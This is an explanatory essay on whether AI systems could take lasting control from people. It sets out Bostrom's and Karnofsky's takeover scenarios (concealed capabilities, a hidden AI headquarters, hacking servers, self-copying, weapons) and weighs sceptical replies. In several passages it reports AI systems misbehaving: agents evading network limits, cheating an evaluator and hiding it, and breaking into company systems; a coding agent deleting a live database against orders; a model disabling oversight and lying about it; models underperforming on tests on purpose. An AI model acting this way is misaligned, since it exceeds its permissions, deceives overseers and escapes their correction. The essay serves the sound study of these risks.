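# Could autonomous machines take control from people? The knowledge, judgement and collective action it would require

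## What would count as a machine takeover?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain lasting power to decide what happens in the world, against people's will and without their being able to reverse it. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised concerns of this kind in the mid-twentieth century. Regulators have since taken up a broader version. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four systemic risks that need assessment, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026).

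In a takeover, people lose control against their will, and machines gain it and keep it. An AI that seizes a bank's computers for an afternoon doesn't meet this definition, because it holds power only briefly. A government that hands its tax office to a machine, and could take it back, hasn't lost anything against its will. A machine that wrecks an electricity grid without being able to run anything in its place does enormous harm but gains little control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose this ability through disruption alone, without any machine gaining it.

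*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes AI systems that "wholly disempower" the humans trying to control them, but a takeover probably would not have to be that complete. Chin and colleagues observe that people can lose control at a minor level and keep it at a higher one. The reverse is just as possible. A town might still choose its mayor while machines settled every question about energy, weapons and computing. That would be a takeover if people could no longer overrule the machines on those questions.

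### Models, instances and agents

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Developers set those numbers by training the model, which means exposing it to huge quantities of text, images or audio and adjusting it until it picks up the patterns. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was written with guidance from over 100 experts, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage refines the model, partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones.

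A stored model does nothing until a computer runs it. Each running copy is called an instance, and a company can run many instances of one model at once. "The AI" in a takeover story might therefore be one instance or a million, and taking control would pose quite different problems in each case.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, with little human direction. Developers build one by connecting a model to software that gives it a memory, a web browser and the use of a computer. The model chooses a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. A rogue deployment is a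 set of agents running without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them.

Superintelligence means an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The definition of takeover doesn't mention superintelligence, and writers disagree about whether it is necessary. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions of loss of control and found that some writers tie the danger to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Russell's wording doesn't specify what the machine must be capable of.

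### Neither extinction nor accident

Takeover and extinction are different events, though people often speak of them as one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may survive and even prosper but have lost all meaningful influence over civilisation's course and any realistic way to regain it. A lasting takeover is one route to permanent disempowerment, and it need not kill anyone. Extinction could also happen without a takeover, for example if a human group used AI to help design a plague that killed everyone.

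The two claims also need different supporting arguments. Predicting extinction requires explaining why scattered populations in very different circumstances would all fail to survive. Predicting a takeover doesn't require that, but it does require explaining how machines would hold power over billions of living people who might want it back.

Classifying scenarios by damage can obscure whether a takeover has occurred, because damage scales measure harm and a takeover concerns who decides. Stix and colleagues sort loss of control by severity and persistence into "deviation" (some harm, easy to contain), "bounded" loss (great damage, containable with difficulty) and "strict" loss (maximal and permanent, as in extinction). They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and could put an economic cost on only 12, of which four ended in extinction. They left out disempowerment as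 too uncertain, which is reasonable for their method but removes the outcome closest to a takeover. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count permanent disempowerment as an existential risk alongside extinction, reasoning that humanity could not recover from either.

Accidents also fall short of takeover. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI got round network restrictions, communicated across runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN panel's brief on the case, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, reports that no human directed the individual steps. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers regard the attack as the first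 real-world instance of a loss-of-control scenario, though its immediate consequences were limited. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, attributes the intrusion to models using misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks.

Whether this was "loss of control" depends on the definition. The UN panel, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses the phrase whenever people have no dependable way to steer, limit or shut down an autonomous system, which was arguably the case for some weeks. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and people did stop these agents. Stix and colleagues had already found the same disagreement in a smaller case, in which a coding agent wiped a company's live database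 after being explicitly told to change nothing. That counts as loss of control under the European code's definition but not under the Safety Report's. Because the phrase can cover anything from a deleted database to the end of human rule, it is a poor guide to whether machines could take control from people. The panel fairly warns that stopping the 2026 agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones, but breaking into a company is also far short of governing.

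### Losing control without a fight

A machine takeover is the extreme case of active loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. Loss of control is passive when people hand decisions to AI and so lose the ability to steer, without any machine seizing control.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how a passive takeover might unfold. Firms that let AI make their decisions outcompete those that refuse. Managers reduce oversight because it slows work down. Each step saves time or money and seems sensible when it is taken. Eventually the economy becomes too complex for people to run without AI, and removing AI from the country's defences would put the country in danger.

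Passive loss of control may end in a state that closely resembles a takeover, but it requires less of the machines. They need only be good at the jobs people give them, with no deception, plan or cooperation against anyone. Showing that machines lack the judgement for a coup therefore doesn't rule out passive loss of control. Nor does growing dependence prove that machines could win a contest for control, although it would leave them less to seize. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes a mixed case, in which weaknesses caused by AI accumulate gradually until a trigger causes people to lose control.

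### Why motive can wait

Whether machines could take control is a separate question from whether they would try. In Bengio and colleagues' analysis, a loss of control would require machines to have sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity to do so.

The propensity could come from a person who instructs a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that machines should be freer. Training might also instil a goal nobody intended. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The propensity doesn't require hostility either. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that extra resources and continued operation can be useful for finishing any task,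 though they add that not every capable system must seek them. Since these origins change little about what a successful takeover would require, it makes sense to assume a system makes the attempt and ask whether it could succeed.

The separation isn't perfect. A machine whose goal was only to keep running would need less power than one whose goal was to reorganise the world economy. Measurement is a worse problem. Tests of ability record what a system does, and in some experiments models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would bring restrictions. A poor result can therefore mean that a model cannot do something or that it did not do it when asked. The environment also blurs the separation, because what a machine can do depends partly on the access and permissions people have given it.

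### What a machine would have to be able to do

Bengio and colleagues give a non-exhaustive list of seven capabilities relevant to loss of control. They define each by what a system does, without assuming that the system is conscious.

| Capability | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Acting autonomously, making and carrying out plans, delegating, using many tools, and reaching short- and long-term goals despite obstacles |
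| Deception | Behaviour that systematically gives others false beliefs, including about the system's own aims and actions |
| Theory of mind | Inferring and predicting people's beliefs, motives and reasoning |
| Situational awareness | Using information about itself, its setting and how people can modify it, such as knowing that a test is under way |
| Oversight evasion | Getting round monitoring or switching it off |
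| Persuasion | Convincing people to believe or do certain things |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Creating or maintaining copies or variants of itself in various circumstances |

They report that experts do not agree on exactly which combination or level of these capabilities would be enough. In February 2026, they judged that AI systems showed early signs of such capabilities, mostly in laboratories, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. In one laboratory test, a model told to reach its goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false answers about it. By July, part of that judgement was out of date, because agents were evading restrictions and hiding their conduct on real company networks.

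Uuk and colleagues graded the research behind a similar list of eight properties. Across 19 studies, they found the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible". This grade reflects the quality of the studies, not the probability of losing control, and covers only systems available up to mid-2025. It also doesn't measure ability alone, because the eight properties include self-preservation and learning the wrong goals, which are closer to motives than to abilities.

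Most of the Safety Report's seven capabilities would help a system escape its supervisors. A takeover may well require that first, but being able to escape does not necessarily make a system able to hold power over the world. Holding power also requires getting things done in the world, which adds three further requirements.

Practical knowledge is knowing how things work in a particular place. Some of it is tacit, meaning that people use it but have not written it down or cannot. Some is dispersed, meaning that many people and organisations each hold facts about their own circumstances, with no central record. Judgement is the ability to tell what matters in a new situation and act well without a rule to follow or quick feedback. Collective action means many parties acting together. It becomes a problem when all of them would gain by doing so but each has reason to hold back.

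Running a port takes knowledge, judgement and collective action. A crane driver can feel how a container will swing in a gusty wind, and a foreman knows which haulier never turns up on a Friday, though neither is written in a manual. If fog closes the channel while two ships wait outside, one with fruit going bad and the other with cargo papers that look slightly wrong, the harbour master has to decide which matters more, and may not learn for weeks whether the choice was right. When the yard is full, every haulier would benefit if they all sent trucks overnight, but night drivers cost more and each firm would rather the others paid. Machines that had taken control would need to manage thousands of places like this themselves or keep the people who already do.

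Sceptics have long based their case on requirements like these. The British social scientist Perri 6 made an early version of the argument in a 2001 article.

### Never, not yet, and not in time

The claim that machines couldn't do something, such as run the port, can mean at least three things. It can mean that there is a barrier in principle, so no machine could ever do it, whatever its design and however long it had. It can mean only that no existing system can do it. Or it can mean that a machine could learn the work, but only through years of visible mistakes on a real quay, and that people would notice and step in before it had learned.

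Each claim needs different evidence. Establishing a barrier in principle takes an argument that covers every possible machine, and one working counterexample refutes it. A list of failures is not enough, however long. A claim about present systems can be tested, but it goes out of date. If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every seven months, it grows about elevenfold in two years; if it doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold. The same test result therefore supports very different expectations depending on the rate of growth, and neither rate may apply to work outside software.

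The claim about time and cost is the hardest to assess because it depends on both how fast machines could acquire what they lack and how fast people would detect the attempt, agree about it and act. If a machine would need ten years to meet a requirement, that delay protects people only if they use it to respond.

People on both sides of the debate tend to confuse these claims. Bengio and colleagues describe some doubters who think AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, and others who expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour and stop it. The first group claims that a takeover is impossible in principle, while the second predicts that people will prevent it in time, so refuting one claim doesn't refute the other. Believers make the opposite mistake when they show that a machine could in principle acquire some ability and then treat the ability as practically acquired.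 Self-sufficient AI, meaning systems with enough robots, factories and power to maintain and copy themselves without any humans, breaks no known law of nature, but nobody has built it. How hard it would be to build depends on the mines and factories it would need and the years they would take to set up.

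## Why do some researchers think machines could win?

Researchers who think a takeover could succeed give two arguments. In the older one, a single AI becomes so much more capable than people that nobody can counter what it does. In the newer one, the AIs are no cleverer than skilled people, but there are hundreds of millions of them. The two are worth keeping apart because an objection that weakens one often doesn't affect the other.

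### One machine with an unanswerable lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the first argument its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines an AI with what he calls cognitive superpowers. As Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarises them in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, the AI could do research to build better AI, break into software all over the world, manipulate people, make a fortune quickly, plan better than any human, and design cheap weapons that could overpower existing armies.

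In Bostrom's account of how a machine could take power, the system first becomes skilled at AI research, which it can use to acquire the other abilities it needs. It repeatedly improves its own design, then hides what it can do while it gathers resources, and acts openly only when people can no longer stop it. Bostrom calls its position at that point a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The system can also use some abilities to make up for others it lacks. For example, if it can't do physical work, it can earn or steal money and pay people to do it.

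The argument depends on its first step, that AI will keep accelerating its own improvement. A technology can speed up work on its successor without causing an explosion of progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier released in 1959, which must have saved some time for the engineers designing the next one. For AI's improvement to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort would have to at least double the software's performance, many times in a row. If the first generation of AI researchers doubled the performance of the second, but the second improved the third by only a factor of 1.5, the burst would slow almost as soon as it began. Based on past efficiency gains in several kinds of software, the paper puts the chance of sustained acceleration at roughly even, which is high enough to worry about but too low to treat the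 first step as settled.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute restated the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose title states their conclusion. They don't claim to know how a superintelligence would win. A beginner playing a strong chess program can be sure he will lose without knowing which move will beat him. For the same reason, it is unreasonable to demand a full account of how a machine would win before taking the danger seriously. But chess players start with the same pieces, so skill decides the game. A grandmaster who started with only a king and two pawns would lose to many club players, and an AI that started without property, legal standing or a body might be in a similar position.

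### Three hundred million ordinary workers

Karnofsky thinks AIs could defeat humanity without being superintelligent, by which he means that people could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. He imagines AIs that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and supposes that they coordinate to overthrow humanity. He argues that people would be right to worry if a huge population of skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet, and that a population of AIs should worry them for the same reason.

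The size of that population follows from how much more computation it takes to train a model than to run a copy. Once the model is trained, whoever owns the machines that trained it can use them to run a great many copies. Karnofsky takes his figures from "biological anchors", a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing needs of advanced AI partly by comparison with the brain. He assumes that training the model takes 10³⁰ operations and that running a copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second.

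Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is roughly 317 million years, or enough to run 317 million instances for a year each. Karnofsky rounds this to 300 million. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, more than a hundred times the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's roughly five billion people of working age.

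His footnotes show that he had wide latitude in choosing the inputs. He assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate. His figure for training compute is about ten times her central estimate of what would be available in 2036, the year of his scenario. With her central estimate for running each copy and the same training compute, the population drops to about 32 million. Karnofsky says that using her central assumptions throughout would raise the total, which can be right only if the compute needed for training rises by a larger factor than the compute needed to run each copy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for training GPT-4, so Karnofsky's model would need nearly 50,000 times as much. If training runs kept growing 4.5-fold a year, as they have since 2010, they would reach that size about seven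 years after GPT-4, well before 2036.

The calculation gives a total amount of running time, and the number of instances that could run at once depends on how long training took. If the computers took a year to perform 10³⁰ operations, they could then run 317 million instances at once, or about 1.3 billion if training took three months. An instance needs no sleep or weekends, so it can work more than four times as many hours in a year as a full-time employee.

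### From numbers to money, property and force

A large population of AIs running on someone else's computers does not have control, because the owner can switch the computers off. Karnofsky therefore has to explain how the AIs would use their numbers to gain power.

AI instances with the skills of well-paid scientists, software engineers and financial traders could first earn a great deal of money, then use it to buy or rent hardware to run more instances. Some could work on using computing power more efficiently, so that the same hardware could run more of them. Karnofsky thinks the number could quickly reach billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

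Karnofsky's argument depends on the AIs getting an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run servers and factories without interference. They would need one because most servers are concentrated in a few areas, which people could attack or shut down if they realised what was happening. Human allies might rent or buy a site for the AIs, so that the authorities would see only property that officially belonged to people. Alternatively, the AIs might exploit security holes in a company's own servers, so that its managers would see them working on profitable projects while they actually did something else. If AIs already operated many of a country's drones, they might defend a piece of territory or strike a deal with a government.

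From a secure base, the AIs could manufacture military equipment, infiltrate computers until they could disable or control most of everyone else's weapons, develop a biological weapon, or combine these. They wouldn't need to be stronger than the whole world at first. Karnofsky points out that many relatively small countries can make others hesitate to attack them, and a headquarters that looked suspicious but not like a war might gain time by causing the same hesitation.

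He expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. In a revolution, rebels mostly avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail, then move quickly when they see a chance to win together. He also doesn't think people would be safe just because many companies and governments had their own AIs. If those AIs sided with one another, the outcome would depend on the total strength of AIs against people. This reasoning depends on AI instances cooperating, which he assumes for the sake of argument.

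Keeping the number of AIs small might not help much either. If people restricted human-level AI to a small fraction of the world's computers, an escaped AI could spread to the rest, which the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped AI could hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit a few people and rent more machines. To outsiders, the rentals might look like an investment firm buying server time.

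The three steps aren't equally convincing. Earning money online is close to what the imagined AIs are built to do. Keeping a hidden headquarters is harder, because somebody has to provide electricity, cooling and repairs for the servers. The account of force is the least developed, and its options would have very different results. Control of the world's weapons would give the AIs a means of governing, while a plague could kill their opponents but also the people who keep the power stations running.

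### How many instances could run at once?

Karnofsky's estimate divides the available computation by the amount each AI needs, so the number of AIs falls in proportion as that amount rises. Since late 2024, developers have got better results from reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. Those steps take more computation, and an early version of OpenAI's o3 model cost around $3,000 per task at its highest setting. If human-level work needed a thousand times the computation that Karnofsky assumed, his 300 million workers would become 300,000, about the size of a large company. That many AIs might still be dangerous, but people would far outnumber them.

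High prices have tended to fall. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of summaries from a research institute that tracks the industry, reports that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a $3,000 task would cost about $230 after one year and $18 after two. However, the measurement covers mathematics, science and games of skill, where answers are easy to mark. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* cautions that part of the fall may come from small models that imitate larger ones. These small models do disproportionately well on benchmarks but seem more brittle elsewhere, and below some size a model may be too small to make a capable agent.

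The supply of hardware is growing too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* combined a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency with a 2.5-fold yearly gain in computing power, and concluded that the "AI population" could grow about 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by less than 5 per cent. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) found that the world's capacity for running agents had grown nearly twice as fast as its raw computing power. High running costs therefore seem more likely to delay growth in the number of agents than to limit it permanently, unless the small, cheap models turn out to be unfit for the work.

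Estimates of how many AIs existing hardware can run depend heavily on the method. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* put the number for OpenAI at about 7 million, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to around 300 million. OpenAI's models were producing about 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so that output was equivalent to 80 million workers. But on software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, which lowers the number to between 2.4 and 24 million. The 7 million estimate is a compromise between these methods.

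The same study also used a method closer to Karnofsky's, dividing OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's. The result was about 100,000 workers, some 70 times fewer than the other method gave. Since two reasonable methods gave such different results for one company in one month, a projection to 2036 should have very wide error bars in both directions.

Estimates for the whole world are larger. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) based their estimate on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits AI chip production. They found that hardware produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable current models. Epoch AI puts the range at 33 to 171 million running at the same time. In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion with cheap models. Karnofsky's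 number no longer looks far-fetched, though delays in building data centres could limit how many agents can run.

No single company would control all those agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If that share held, the three could together run between 7 million and 51 million top-quality agents. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects fewer agents but assumes they would be much faster. By the end of 2027, a leading company could use 6 per cent of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person.

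All of these figures measure capacity, which is weak evidence of how many agents are working together. The 2025 study's closest measure of actual activity was ChatGPT's traffic, about 4 billion messages a day, but those messages belonged to separate conversations with separate customers rather than one shared project. Epoch AI summarizes an argument by the economist Phil Trammell that even with millions of automated researchers, progress may be limited by how well anyone can divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results.

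The agents are also not yet the workers Karnofsky describes. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a test from November 2026 in which six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. There are now as many agents as in Karnofsky's scenario, or nearly as many, but they do not yet have the general competence that would make such numbers frightening.

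### Does intelligence bring power?

Both arguments treat better thinking, or more of it, as a path to control. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that the path is so direct. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person in modern America can order drinks from across the ocean. The modern person is more powerful because of knowledge, tools and institutions that other people built up over centuries. An AI only as clever as a person would likewise get most of its power from access to society, and people can refuse to employ it, pay it or give it rights.

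Grace applies the same reasoning to weapons. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. She thinks anyone who expects a machine slightly better than one person to outdo a project of that size is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

Grace's evidence from daily life supports the same conclusion. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, an advantage that falls far short of controlling the world. Elephants don't rule gnats either, despite being more intelligent. Grace disputes the objection that people are too similar in ability for the income figures to be useful evidence about superintelligence. In chess, the gap between the best and worst players may be as wide as the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random. Still, no person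 has as large an advantage over the rest of humanity as Bostrom's AI would have, so the income figures can't settle what would happen with an advantage that large.

Grace also questions how much room there is above human performance. People can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and a superintelligence probably couldn't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. In contests, both sides often improve, so superb AI prosecutors would face superb AI defence lawyers. People would have AI tools too, so the gap that matters is between an independent AI and a person with similar technology. That gap could be small for large, slow tasks such as scientific research, though Grace thinks independent AIs would keep an advantage where events move fast.

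These objections weaken Bostrom's argument more than Karnofsky's. Karnofsky imagines a population of 300 million AIs rather than one clever individual, and Grace allows that AI systems which together outmatched a large number of people could make great progress. She also guesses that AIs would be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating. But her point about ownership weakens Karnofsky's first step, in which the AIs earn a fortune. When AIs do valuable work, the proceeds normally go to the people who own them. If ten million instances wrote software for a company, the company would get rich, and the instances would have nothing unless they could divert the money. To get a fortune, they would have to commit fraud on a vast scale, which auditors, banks and other AIs would all have some chance of noticing.

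Grace's broadest objection is that the case for AI risk would also apply to corporations, which pursue goals, seek power and do things no individual could, yet haven't taken the world from humanity. The natural reply is that corporations consist of people, who are hard to coordinate, have their own interests and can't be copied, while AIs might not have these limits. This answers the comparison, but it adds claims about AI that need their own evidence, as Grace meant the comparison to show.

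Defenders of the takeover argument can also reply that even if slightly superhuman AI weren't strong enough, companies would go on building more capable systems until one system or group of systems could win. This would be decisive if everyone else's capabilities stayed the same. A modern soldier could defeat far more opponents than a soldier with a sword could, but still can't conquer a country alone, because everyone else's weapons have improved too and power still depends on getting others to follow. Whether defences would keep up with AI depends largely on how fast AI improves and whether the AIs that people use for defence stay on their side. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

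### The world of 2036

Karnofsky says little about what governments would be doing meanwhile. At 2021 prices, 10³⁰ operations would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. If prices halved every two and a half to four years, they would still cost between $150 billion and $750 billion in 2036. States would be interested in a project of that size, and rivals such as the United States and China would have reasons to steal it, sabotage it or hurry to copy it.

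Rivalry between countries could help or hinder the machines. A government might put its new AIs to work on weapons, surveillance and mining instead of the scientific research that Karnofsky imagines, and it might watch them closely. But it might also house them in a fortified site with its own power supply, built to survive a rival's attack. The machines would then have something very close to an AI headquarters without having to trick anyone into building it. A country that came second in the race would also be under pressure to catch up quickly and skimp on safety.

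A company would also struggle to find useful work for hundreds of millions of AI workers that arrived all at once. Inventions have to go through prototypes, factories, trials and regulators before they make money, and a new medicine has typically taken 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to market. Some of this would be easier with AIs than with people, since AIs could supervise one another and many research problems can easily be split into parts. Businesses might also have had years to get used to earlier systems. But if the first company to build human-level AI had only a year or two before its rivals caught up, it probably couldn't make full use of 300 million instances in that time.

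Karnofsky's conclusion might survive with a much smaller population, because the number of instances matters less than what they could get hold of. A few million capable instances with weapons and a safe base could threaten civilisation, while 300 million with neither might only be very expensive to run.

### What the machines already have

Bostrom and Karnofsky both assume that their machines start with considerable advantages, the first of which is practical knowledge. Bostrom's AI designs weapons that work when somebody builds them, and Karnofsky's AI instances can do whatever a remote worker does, including the parts of the job that the worker learned from colleagues and never wrote down.

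In these scenarios, the machines also have the judgement to know when to stop hiding and attack, although no machine or person has ever practised taking over the world. They act as one because Bostrom imagines a single system, while Karnofsky assumes that separate AIs would coordinate and suggests in a footnote that they could open email accounts and write to each other. They find people who will provide signatures, warehouses or physical labour, knowingly or not. Their chips, electricity supply and factories keep working even after the machines turn against the people who run them.

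## Is there a proof that machines can never match human intelligence?

Bostrom and Karnofsky both assume that people can build a machine at least as capable as a skilled human. A proof that no such machine is possible would rule out both scenarios. Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith believe they have proved this in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). In a review of the book, the AI researcher Walid Saba (2022) called it perhaps the strongest case yet against human-level AI.

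Landgrebe and Smith mean "never" literally. They deny that engineers could build a machine with even the general intelligence of a crow. Their second edition (2025) keeps the core argument, and they defended it again in an October 2026 essay, *Why machines will still not rule the world*.

### The steps of the argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system.
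2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let a computer reproduce its behaviour.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software, which requires a model of that kind.
4. Therefore no machine can equal human intelligence.
5. Machines could rule the world only if they at least equalled human intelligence, so they never will.

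The publisher's description gives only two reasons for the conclusion, that the brain is complex and that it can't be modelled. These aren't enough, because the conclusion also depends on the claim that a machine has to emulate the brain. The step from intelligence to ruling needs a separate argument.

The argument is materialist. It assumes that the brain obeys physical laws and doesn't rely on a soul or anything else outside physics. Its premises are that a computer can only execute algorithms and that an algorithm implements a mathematical model. If nobody can obtain an adequate model of the brain, faster chips won't help.

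### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, whose behaviour people can predict from equations and rules. A clock is a logic system, and so are many machines with thousands of parts, because a complicated system isn't necessarily complex in their sense.

A hurricane is complex in that it keeps drawing in new air and water, so it has no fixed list of parts. Heat from the sea drives it and stops it from settling down. A tiny difference in its state today can put it over a different town next week. *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, by the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) in *Dialectica*, lists seven such features from Landgrebe and Smith's book. Others include parts that interact in different ways depending on what they are, and a shifting boundary with the surroundings. Landgrebe and Smith hold that brains, languages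 and societies have these features too.

Non-ergodicity is the feature that matters most for AI. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking across all the cases at once, but in a non-ergodic process the two averages can differ. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gambling example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average of the two is 1.05, so the game appears to pay 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake, a loss of about 5 per cent a round.

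If a large crowd starts with £100 each, the average holding after a hundred rounds is about £13,000 because a few players win enormous sums, but the typical player has about 50p. Someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge what would happen to almost everyone. Landgrebe and Smith add that real complex systems are much less regular than this game.

Landgrebe and Smith apply the idea to machine learning. Developers train a model by reducing its average error on a set of examples. That average reliably predicts later errors only if later cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition because it keeps producing situations unlike any in the training data, so low error in training does not guarantee good performance afterwards.

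This is correct, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't make success impossible. A newly qualified doctor has no guarantee of coping with her first real emergency either, but most do. Landgrebe and Smith would say that she copes because her brain can respond adequately to a new situation without preparation. That may be so, but they set out to prove that machines can't do the same, and the mathematics of averages doesn't prove it.

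### Language, social life and will

*There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) first argued this from conversation: general intelligence requires the ability to converse as people do, and no program can reproduce that ability because there can be no mathematical model of how people behave in dialogue. Each remark changes the context for the next, so speakers are soon in a situation that no earlier conversation quite matches.

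Even judging how long to pause in a conversation is difficult. The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, repeats their example, in which the right length depends on whether the occasion is a memorial dinner, a cocktail party or an argument among Parisian intellectuals. It also depends on the other person's social standing, or on whether he has just looked at his phone.

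Landgrebe and Smith extend this to social and moral behaviour, arguing that nobody could collect a representative sample of human dialogue or ethics to train a network on. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they go further and maintain that mathematics can't model will or consciousness, so machines will never have them. They compare the apparent mind of a computer to the value of a dollar bill, which would be only paper if nobody treated it as money. In the same way, they say, a computer's apparent thinking would be only a physical process if nobody described it as thinking.

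The claim about conversation has held up worst since 2022. In 2023, an anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* observed that language models had mastered syntax and were making progress with meaning. According to the publicity for the second edition, Landgrebe and Smith's arguments already apply to systems such as ChatGPT. In their 2026 essay, they describe language models as partial models that capture regular features, such as mostly correct syntax, but cannot capture the total behaviour of the brain.

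This answer saves the thesis but makes it less useful. According to the book, a machine with inadequate models would, for example, fail to understand a pun or answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the computer scientist William Rapaport points out that people do these things too. If a machine with partial models can hold a useful conversation on almost any subject, then it can do much of what people do with language without a model of the whole.

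### What a proof would need

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three senses of "impossible". Something is technically impossible if today's technology can't do it, physically impossible if it would break a law of physics, and mathematically impossible if mathematics alone rules out a solution. They mostly claim mathematical impossibility, and one of their examples is the halting problem.

The halting problem is to write a program that can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a second program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong either way, so nobody can write one, however good the hardware.

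Rapaport objects that the book contains no proof of this kind for complex systems. It mainly goes through the known types of mathematical model and explains why each one fails. He notes that the authors often qualify their claims with words such as "known", "existing" and "available". Their survey may well show that no current method can model a brain, but to show that this is impossible in principle, they would also have to rule out methods nobody has thought of yet.

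Saba makes a similar objection. He is convinced that the mind is beyond any known mathematics, but not that it always will be, because somebody may discover the mathematics that mental processes require.

The foreword to the first edition addresses this possibility, comparing hope for new mathematics to hope for new physics that would permit a perpetual motion machine. According to the foreword, the discovery would have to be more far-reaching than Newton and Leibniz's invention of calculus, and the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded that such an advance would never come.

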